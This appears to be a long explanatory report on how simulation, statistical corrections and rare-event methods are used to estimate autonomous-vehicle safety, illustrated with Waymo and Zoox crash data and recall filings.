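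If that figure holds up, AlpaSim's results must be closely related to what happens on the road, which is more than the OmniDreams ranking shows. But "up to" means that the other metrics improved by less. A system can also behave differently in simulation even when the results are closely related. Suppose the distance between a car and other vehicles is always half as large in simulation as on the road, so that 2 metres becomes 1. Every simulated distance is wrong, but a developer with enough real drives to discover the pattern can predict other real distances from the simulated ones.

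## How much real driving can simulation replace in a safety estimate?

A developer can use a few real drives to correct the results of thousands of simulated ones. *Sim2Val*, which NVIDIA researchers published in June 2025, gives a formula for how many real drives this saves. The saving can be large for things that happen on every drive, such as how closely the car passes other vehicles. It is much smaller for crashes, which are too rare to occur in a few real drives.

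### Correcting the simulator's average

Suppose a developer wants to know how far its cars stay from other vehicles at intersections, on average. It has real drives through four intersections, a simulated copy of each drive, and simulated drives through 1,000 other intersections. These numbers are invented:

| | Real distance | Simulated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection 1 | 6 m | 7 m |
| Intersection 2 | 8 m | 9 m |
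| Intersection 3 | 10 m | 11 m |
| Intersection 4 | 12 m | 13 m |
| Average of these four | 9 m | 10 m |
| Average of the other 1,000 | Unknown | 12 m |

The estimate of 9 metres from the real drives alone is too low, because the two simulated averages show that the four intersections were tighter than usual. The large simulation's estimate of 12 metres is too high, because the pairs show that the simulator adds a metre. Subtracting that metre from 12 gives a better estimate of 11 metres.

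*Sim2Val* does the same calculation in a more general form. Let F be the real result of a drive, G the simulated result, n the number of pairs and k the number of extra simulated drives:

estimate = average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + β × average of G over the k extra drives

Setting β = 1 gives the calculation above. If simulated distances were half the real ones, the best β would be about 2. In general, the best β is the covariance of F and G divided by the variance of G, reduced somewhat if k is small. Statisticians call this method control variates.

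The formula corrects the simulator's average error because it subtracts one simulated average and adds another. If the simulator added another 5 metres to every distance, both simulated averages would rise by 5 and the estimate would still be 11. A simulator with a large average error can therefore still be useful, as long as its results rise and fall with the real ones.

### How many real drives it saves

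Any such estimate depends partly on which drives happened to be in the sample. Its variance measures how much it would change from one sample to another. With n real drives and no simulation, the variance is Var(F)/n. With the best β, it becomes:

variance = (1/n) × (1 − (k/(k+n)) × ρ²) × Var(F)

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. With unlimited simulation, k/(k+n) approaches 1 and the variance approaches (1 − ρ²) × Var(F)/n. A developer then needs only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the real drives to get the same precision:

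| Correlation between simulation and reality | Real drives needed in place of 1,000, with unlimited simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.995 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 190 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.07 | 995 |

Because the formula squares the correlation, a simulator with a correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the real drives.

The same variance can also be written as a sum:

variance = ((1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n+k)) × Var(F)

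Extra simulation reduces only the term containing k. The other term falls only if the developer adds real drives or improves the simulator. *Sim2Val* uses this trade-off to calculate how best to spend a fixed budget. If a real test costs 100 times as much as a simulated one, the best mix is about 21 simulated drives for each real one at a correlation of 0.9, and about six at 0.5.

Robotics researchers use a close relative of this method, called prediction-powered inference. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robot arms and similar machines, using a few paired trials to correct many simulated ones. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) calculates one confidence interval for the correction and another for the simulated average, then adds them. It assigns about 90% of the permitted chance of error to the correction, which depends on the few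 real trials.

### NVIDIA's road test

The NVIDIA researchers tried their method on real roads with an end-to-end driving policy and the company's own neural reconstruction simulator. They cut the drives into ten-second events. For each one, the simulator replayed the first two seconds of the recording and the policy then drove for eight. They had 138 paired events and 781 extra simulated ones at intersections, and 75 and 423 on curvy roads. The paper gives no units for the results, but they are presumably in metres:

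| Measurement | Estimate from real drives alone | Estimate with simulation added | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest vehicle, intersections | 10.56 | 9.59 | 82.9% |
| Distance to nearest vehicle, curvy roads | 10.77 | 11.94 | 69.5% |
| Distance from lane centre, intersections | 0.71 | 0.69 | 81.7% |
| Distance from lane centre, curvy roads | 0.64 | 0.66 | 74.3% |

Adding simulation shrinks the 95% margin of error for the distance to other vehicles at intersections from about 2.0 metres to 0.8. Without simulation, the researchers would have needed about 807 real events to get the same precision, nearly six times as many as they used. Simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995, so the simulator's accuracy hardly limited the gain. With only 781 extra simulated events, the formula allows a variance reduction of at most 85%, even for a perfect simulator.

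This is good evidence that the method can reduce the amount of real driving needed, but a correlation of 0.995 is less impressive than it sounds. It is high partly because an empty intersection produces a large distance both in simulation and in reality, and a crowded one a small distance in both, almost whatever the policy does. The published variance implies that the distances at intersections had a standard deviation of about 12 metres. With that spread, a correlation of 0.995 leaves a typical error of about 1.2 metres in a single event, even after the best correction. That error could be the difference between a near miss and a collision.

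The appendix also describes the distance as the one at ten seconds, so a car that passed within centimetres of another vehicle at six seconds could have plenty of room by then.

### When the simulator predicts almost nothing

The researchers also tested a four-legged robot whose walking policy was trained in simulation. They gave it 200 velocity commands and measured how far its velocity departed from each command over two seconds. The correlation between the simulated and real errors was only 0.07, so adding 400 simulated trials reduced the variance of the estimated real error by just 0.3%.

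*Sim2Val* then trained a small neural network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but 50 of the 200 pairs were used for training and could not be used in the estimate. *Sim2Val* claims that a developer would have needed 38% more real tests to do as well without simulation. That figure appears to ignore the 50 training pairs. If they are counted, the variance fell by about 6%, which is equivalent to roughly a dozen extra tests.

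Such a network is more useful if it can learn from pairs that the developer already has. The researchers tried this with nuPlan, using open-loop tests to predict the results of closed-loop tests, which take more computation. A network trained only on kinds of scene that were not in the test still improved the predictions.

*Sim2Val* suggests that recordings from an earlier software version could replace the simulated results. This might help because each update makes the miles already driven harder to use. A developer could run the new version through some of the same situations and measure how well the old results predict the new ones, but none of the paper's experiments tests this.

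### From average distances to crashes

The researchers say that their method estimates averages, and that a full validation must also measure rare, extreme results and target known kinds of failure. They also assume that both the real and the simulated drives are random samples of the driving the car will do, but test fleets often concentrate on interesting or dangerous situations. If the pairs came from a crowded city centre and the extra simulations from quiet suburbs, the simulator's two averages would no longer cancel.

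In principle, the method could estimate a crash rate. F would be 1 for a drive with a crash and 0 for one without, so its average would be the proportion of drives that crashed. But 138 ten-second events at 25 miles an hour cover only about 15 kilometres. At the US rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres, the chance of a crash in any of them is about one in 50,000. If there is none, there is no correlation to measure, and the formula gives a crash rate of zero whatever happens in the simulator.

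Near-crashes are more common than crashes, but they may be harder to predict than average distances. In the nuPlan experiment, the researchers measured how often the car came within one second of a collision at intersections. The open-loop and closed-loop results had a correlation of about 0.43, and a correlation that high would save at most 18% of the closed-loop tests. Both kinds of test were simulated, so the correlation with real near-crashes might be higher or lower.

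Even an excellent simulator of fatal crashes would leave a lot of real driving to do. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a fatality rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles of driving. A correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real outcomes would reduce that to about 1.7 billion.

### Making rare crashes common

Simulated crashes are also rare if the simulated traffic is realistic, so even a fast simulator can spend most of its time on uneventful driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common than they really are, then gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate.

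Suppose a van cuts in front of the tested car in one encounter out of 10,000, and one cut-in out of ten leads to a crash. The tester can simulate ordinary traffic, or make the van cut in half the time:

| | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated encounters | 5,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Cut-ins | 500 | 500 |
| Crashes | 50 | 50 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated crashes per encounter | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

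The weight is the ordinary probability of the cut-in divided by its probability in the test, or 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The general formula is:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over the n tests of (1 if the car crashed, otherwise 0) × weight

If a test includes several altered decisions, the program multiplies their ratios to get the weight. Any crash that could happen in ordinary traffic must also be possible in the altered traffic, or the estimate will be too low.

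A related method called subset simulation breaks a rare event into more common steps. If one drive in 100 comes within two seconds of a collision, one in 100 of those comes within half a second, and one in 100 of those ends in a crash, then one drive in a million ends in a crash. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that each step is easier to estimate than the rare event itself.

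### Training traffic to be dangerous

The van example has one dangerous manoeuvre. In real traffic, any of a dozen vehicles could do something dangerous at any moment, and most of their possible actions would be harmless. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control when one of these vehicles drives dangerously. At each critical moment, a separate calculation picks the vehicle that poses the greatest threat and the manoeuvre it should attempt. The network sets the probability that the vehicle attempts it, while all the others drive normally.

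Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning gets almost no useful feedback. Feng and colleagues therefore removed from the training data every moment when no nearby vehicle could affect whether a crash happened soon, which eliminated 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

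They then measured how many tests it took to estimate a simulated car's crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m on a two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| 25 km on a three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| A busy roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

Feng and colleagues also report cutting the amount of testing needed by a factor of more than 100,000 when a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The safety estimate reached the required precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. However, they used a simpler traffic model in these tests to make the work manageable, and they sent the virtual vehicles' positions to the car by radio, so the tests did not check whether its sensors would have detected the vehicles.

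The network's reward depended on how precise the estimate was, so it could increase its reward by never having the traffic attempt a certain dangerous manoeuvre. The crashes that manoeuvre would cause would then be missing from the results, and the estimate would look more precise than it was. Feng and colleagues found that one way of training the network did lead to crash rates that were too low. They solved this by collecting the training data from traffic that tried the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time, whatever the network had learned.

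### The traffic model sets the answer

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning they have the same expected value as a test in ordinary simulated traffic. They checked this with 234 million tests in such traffic, and the crash rates agreed. This shows only that their shortcut gives the same answer as the long simulation. Both would be wrong if the simulated drivers behaved differently from real ones.

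Suppose real vans cut in three times in 10,000 encounters instead of once. The true crash rate is then 0.00003, three times the tester's estimate of 0.00001. More simulation would only make the tester more confident in the wrong number. *TeraSim* (2025), which presents a later simulator from this line of research, acknowledges that the accuracy of a crash rate estimate depends on how representative the simulated traffic is. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) warns that rare-event methods often rely on simplified probability models, which can make the traffic less realistic.

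*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* makes a related criticism of a public CARLA competition, which adds up failures in ordinary and critical situations without explaining how the mix of situations relates to real traffic.

### A crash rate for Autoware

In October 2026, several of the same researchers published a more complete version of the test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). To make simulated drivers crash as often as people do, they give each one a small chance, at each moment, of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. A program then repeatedly adjusts the chances of different human errors and reruns the simulation until the mix of crashes resembles the official statistics.

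The resulting traffic has 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. This match is weak evidence of realism, as it was for the earlier traffic model NeuralNDE, because both models were tuned to match real crash rates. Liu and colleagues tuned the types of crash as well as the total.

Simulated drivers can also crash for different reasons and still match those numbers. They might often look away for one second, or occasionally for five, and either habit could produce the right number of crashes between human drivers. But an automated car with fast brakes might avoid nearly all the crashes caused by a one-second lapse and very few of those caused by a five-second one. Its estimated crash rate would then depend on which habit the simulation uses, and the crash statistics can't show which is correct.

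*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies the test to Autoware, an open-source driving software stack. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban test track. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware also failed eight of 14 separate tests of basic skills, such as turning right and responding to a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

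The gap is so large that the conclusion doesn't depend on an accurate traffic model. If the estimate were ten times too high, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as people. But if a system is only 20% safer than human drivers, a modest error in the simulated traffic could reverse the result.

The simulation also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the crash rate does not reflect the errors its perception software would make. Liu and colleagues list simulated sensor data and realistic human behaviour as the main unsolved parts of the sim-to-real gap. They repeated the test on a track with a real car among virtual vehicles and again saw various crashes, but they report no track crash rate comparable with the simulated one.

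The faults Liu and colleagues found are useful whether or not the crash rate is right. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular moment, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light.

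However, the method may be slow to find some faults of this kind, because it uses a model of a human driver instead of the tested software to estimate which moves are dangerous. If the software fails in situations that a person would find easy, nothing in the method makes those situations more frequent in the simulation.

### Failures with causes that nobody modelled

The roundabout fault was unknown to the developers, but the simulator contained everything needed to produce it. Other failures have causes that are missing from the simulator altogether. The total is:

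real failure rate = rate from modelled causes + rate from unmodelled causes

Feng and colleagues, for example, describe a standard way to divide a driving scene into six layers. They modelled the layout of the road and the movement of vehicles, but left out factors such as weather and temporary changes to the road. Running their simulation for more miles would therefore not show how often a car crashes on ice or meets a fire hose lying across the street.

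Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a simulator predicts one crash per million miles, and the car has also driven some real miles without any crash from an unmodelled cause. By the rule used earlier for fatalities, the highest plausible rate of such crashes is 3 divided by the real miles. All the rates below are crashes per million miles, with limits at roughly 95% confidence:

| Simulated miles | Real miles | Rate from modelled causes | Highest plausible rate from unmodelled causes | Highest plausible total |
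|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2 million | 0.4 to 1.6 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 1 billion | 2 million | 0.94 to 1.06 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 100 billion | 2 million | 0.99 to 1.01 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 billion | 30 million | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Increasing the simulated miles from 1 billion to 100 billion lowers the highest plausible total by less than 0.1, while driving another 28 million real miles lowers it by 1.4. A developer who published only the simulated result could claim to know the crash rate to within 1%, when the true rate might be more than twice the published figure.

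The table also assumes that the simulator correctly models the causes it includes. The developer can check this only by comparing the simulator with real traffic.

Adding a missing cause of crashes to the simulator doesn't by itself give a crash rate. Once Waymo can simulate an elephant in the road, its engineers can find out how the car responds and improve that response. To include elephants in a safety estimate, they also need to know how often a car will meet one, and they can do little more than guess if the fleet has never recorded such an event.

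Aviation has the same difficulty. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how engineers use importance sampling to estimate how often two aircraft will come dangerously close, but says these estimates provide no guarantee because the simulated encounters may not include every possible one. For automated driving, *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) argues that developers can't foresee every situation, so in severe cases they must be ready to ground the fleet until they have fixed the problem.

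The formula from *Sim2Val* limits how much real driving a simulator could replace. Suppose 20% of real crashes have causes that the simulator leaves out, and that it predicts every other crash perfectly. For rare events, ρ² is then about 0.8, so even with unlimited simulation the developer still needs 20% of the real driving that would be required without it. If half of the crashes have unmodelled causes, the developer needs at least half. But nobody can work out the share of crashes with unmodelled causes from the simulator, because it can't produce those crashes.

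## What does the road record show about unexpected conditions?

Failures whose causes are missing from the simulator can only be found on the road. Waymo has the largest public record of driverless driving, and its crash statistics are good. But its cars have made a series of mistakes in unusual conditions, and several recurred after Waymo released a fix.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

The best independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

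Companies with automated cars report crashes very differently from human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that until 2025, federal rules made companies report even a car that scraped its underside on the way into a parking lot, while about half of all crashes between human drivers never reach the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' crash descriptions from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. For example, they counted a crash that set off an airbag, but not one where somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which covered about 50 million miles.

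At the human rate, those cars would have had about 203 crashes rather than 64. Given the chance variation in a count this small, the true reduction could be between about 60% and 76%. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count adds more uncertainty, but even if they had wrongly discarded as many Waymo crashes as they kept, the reduction would still be 37%. It seems safe to conclude that Waymo's cars crashed less often, but the exact figure is less reliable.

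The results also varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may partly be due to inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. They are the right group for estimating how many crashes robotaxis prevent, but an easier standard than the careful and competent driver that Waymo's Reference Driver is meant to represent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that during the study period Waymo did not operate driverless cars on freeways, where 22% of human crashes happen. If the human figures include freeways, the comparison probably makes Waymo look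 slightly worse than it should, because freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, but AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. Part of the reduction therefore comes from having fewer people in the cars who could be injured.

Waymo's own figures cover far more driving, with 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. The company claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A March 2026 copy of the safety hub run by Waymo breaks the injury crashes down by type. These are some of the larger groups:

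| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 262 | 10 | −96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 102 | 57 | −44% |
| With a pedestrian | 66 | 5 | −92% |
| With a cyclist | 46 | 7 | −85% |
| Single vehicle | 46 | 2 | −96% |

The other driver probably hit the Waymo in most of the 57 rear-end crashes. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Waymo chose the benchmark for its own figures, but the IIHS study broadly supports them. IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other robotaxi company, because the others don't publish their driverless mileage.

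### What a crash rate leaves out

A car could handle a rare condition very badly without much effect on its overall crash rate. Suppose one mile in 100,000 includes a flood, fire or other unusual hazard, and the car crashes on those miles at 100 times the average human rate. Those miles add 0.00001 × 100 = 0.001 times the human rate to the car's overall rate, so a 68% reduction becomes 67.9%.

Many failures also don't involve a crash. Streetsblog USA mentions vehicles that block emergency responders or bike lanes, or that pass stopped school buses. If a robotaxi passes a school bus while a child is crossing but doesn't hit anyone, the crash rate doesn't change.

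The IIHS study also ended in December 2024, nearly a year before Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways. All the failures below happened after the study ended, in 2025 and 2026.

### What recall filings reveal

When a company finds a safety defect, it has to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For robotaxis, a recall usually means a software update or a new limit on where the cars may drive. The reports describe what the cars did and what the company changed, and from this it is sometimes possible to work out what went wrong:

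- **Unrealistic simulation.** The developer simulated the situation, but the real version was harder.
- **Missing scenario.** The developer never simulated the situation.
- **Wrong specified response.** The car recognised the situation, but its software was set up to respond in the wrong way.
- **Fleet-level effect.** Each car behaves acceptably by itself, but many of them together cause a problem.

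When a car fails to recognise something, outsiders usually can't tell whether the simulation was unrealistic or the scenario was missing from it without the developer's test records. None of the public documents about the failures below show which scenes Waymo or Zoox had simulated, so each classification is provisional.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (Geo News, 2026) reports no injuries.

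The car had detected the water, so the response specified for it appears to have been wrong. The filing doesn't show whether an engineer wrote a rule to slow down or a learned policy produced that behaviour.

The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. It filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles on 6 May. The road restrictions are an interim remedy. They narrow the operational design domain but don't change what a car does when it meets deep water, so they depend on Waymo knowing in advance where floods are likely. NHTSA (2026) required Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy. No second flood incident appears in the recall documents.

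In February 2026, about two months before the incident, Waymo included a flooded cul-de-sac among the demonstrations of its world model. Neither the post nor the recall filing shows whether Waymo had tested the San Antonio car's software on simulated floods, or whether any of those floods were on a faster road. We therefore can't tell from the dates alone whether simulation contributed to the failure.

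### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and wait until the lights go off and the arm folds back. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus but set off again too early.

According to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software includes a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no known problems with school buses until a software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and drove on.

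The specified response was wrong because waiting for the bus conflicted with keeping out of its way. The failure also shows why miles driven with old software may not count after an update. A change to the predictions made the feature that moved the car unsafe, even though nobody had changed that feature. The filing doesn't mention whether Waymo ran the August release through simulated school-bus stops. If it did, either the simulated scenes didn't trigger the behaviour or the test's pass mark didn't catch it.

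Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November, after "successful validation", according to the filing. By then police had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault, but there had been no collisions.

The violations continued. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district had counted 19 by late 2025, at least five of them after Waymo told the district it had fixed the problem. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, and most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual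 traffic control*.

Waymo says the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. This could be true, since people pass stopped school buses too. The company's safety board looked at how often people do this before it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't include those figures. The later violations may also have a different cause from the one Waymo fixed.

### Closed freeway lanes

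Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes. The first three rows below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers the June recall. Most of the later rows come from Potter and from TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian report on the November recalls.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures. |
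| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software. Cars begin to return to the freeways on 25 June. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involve closed lanes. On 5 November, three cars enter a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. |
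| 9 November | Three more incidents follow. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo stops freeway rides in all its markets. |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles. |

The June filing attributes the May incidents to one or both of two causes. In some cases the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, which could mean that the simulation lacked such a scenario or made it unrealistic. In others it may have prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone, which would mean that the specified response was wrong. For example, a car might steer between two cones to avoid a vehicle braking in front of it. One passenger told CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*) that his car sped up among construction signs with police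 in the distance.

The June update was meant to address both causes and make the car slow down whenever it might be in a construction zone. Waymo evidently considered its cars ready for freeways after the April changes and again after the June changes, but both times they later entered closed lanes. Whatever tests Waymo ran on its fixes did not show that the problem would return. This is probably the clearest public evidence of a gap between a developer's expectations and what happened on the road.

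It is harder to tell how much the fixes helped. Waymo calls the recent events "largely isolated incidents", and its cars may well have handled thousands of other closures correctly. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called the events an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering places where people were working. Both descriptions could be accurate, but calculating a failure rate would require the number of closures the cars encountered, which neither Waymo nor the DMV has published.

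The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 5 November. A human driver may well correctly read a closure that the previous driver misread, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a layout that misleads one car can mislead every car that follows until somebody intervenes. Seven incidents on one day are therefore not independent evidence of how often the software fails.

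On 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco briefly used the shoulder to try to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, police weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while someone clears a crash or debris. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car because it seemed obvious what the officer wanted. The June update had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

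Waymo is still working on a remedy for closed lanes and is keeping driverless cars off freeways until then. It says none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the company calls the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". California will lift its restriction when Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

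### A police officer hidden from view

The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an officer directing traffic stopped a Waymo with a hand signal. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A federal crash report from Austin that month, republished in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same crash. It gives the Waymo's speed as 8 miles an hour and records no injuries.

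The software seems to have followed the officer's signal only while it could detect the officer. A human driver would remember the instruction while a passing lorry hid the officer. The published accounts don't show why the software didn't. Waymo may have simulated officers only in full view, in which case this was a missing scenario, or designed the software to drop an instruction once the officer disappeared, in which case the specified response was wrong.

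Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. None of the reports mentions a repeat.

### Smoke at a fire

Zoox's cars had similar trouble recognising smoke. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty robotaxis met heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the car entered the smoke, braked hard and then reversed with guidance from remote staff.

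Zoox recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles in July. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at emergency scenes. The recall covers software installed between 23 April and 15 July, which suggests that later versions contain the fix. Reports of the recall mention only one incident.

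Smoke is hard to sense and to simulate. Lidar pulses scatter off the particles, and a camera may record only a grey area with no clear edge. Zoox might have left smoke out of its simulator or simulated it too simply, and the public documents don't show which.

A week before the recall, the head of NHTSA warned developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. NHTSA doesn't accept that emergency scenes are edge cases, and this seems right, since a large city has fires every day even though any single car may rarely come across one.

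### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

A car can respond safely to a scene it doesn't understand, as long as its software can detect that something is unusual. Developers have several ways to attempt this:

- The software can check conditions against the operational design domain, using weather reports, sensors and maps of planned closures.
- It can compare separate estimates of the same thing. If the camera network detects an open lane and the lidar detects something solid, at least one of them is wrong.
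- It can compare the internal features of a new image with those of the training images, and flag an image that is far from all of them.

Each of these can fail. A network may assign high confidence to a wrong answer, for instance if a gap between two cones looks like an ordinary lane. Different sensors may also produce the same error.

False alarms are also a problem because unfamiliar scenes are so rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 99% of unfamiliar scenes and 0.1% of ordinary ones. In a million scenes, it would flag 99 unfamiliar ones and about 1,000 ordinary ones. If the car stopped for every flagged scene, more than 90% of its stops would be unnecessary.

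Cars therefore usually respond in stages. They may first slow down, which gives the sensors more time and makes any crash less severe. They may then contact a remote employee, who can view the camera feeds and answer a question or suggest a path. If neither step works, the car should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, ideally parked out of the way.

Stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a freeway lane, and a driver approaching at 65 miles an hour notices it from 100 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 44 metres before braking and has 56 metres left to stop. That takes nearly the hardest braking an ordinary car can manage on a dry road, and on a wet road the driver would probably hit the robotaxi. A stationary robotaxi at a fire may also block the fire engine.

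The right fallback depends on the scene, which the car has failed to interpret. The car should stay stopped for a school bus but move if an ambulance needs the lane. *Streetsblog USA* argues that developers should have to state in advance what the car will do in such situations, demonstrate it in tests, and define what remote staff may authorise. It calls for the federal standards that NHTSA is preparing to include these requirements.

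### The San Francisco power cut

Remote staff can also become a bottleneck. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars held up traffic.

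A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive four. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 14 a minute, the backlog grows by four a minute. After an hour, 240 cars are waiting, and the staff will take 24 minutes to reach the next request.

This is the clearest fleet-level effect in the record. Asking for help at a dark traffic light is sensible for one car, and it would pass in a simulation of one car with a remote employee standing by. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff might have needed to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

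Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. It has since updated the whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. The published accounts don't mention another power cut on this scale, so the update may not have faced a comparable test on the road. Waymo could test it in a simulation of hundreds of cars sharing one remote team, but it hasn't said whether it ran one before the power cut or has run one since.

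## What must a developer prove to regulators about its simulator?

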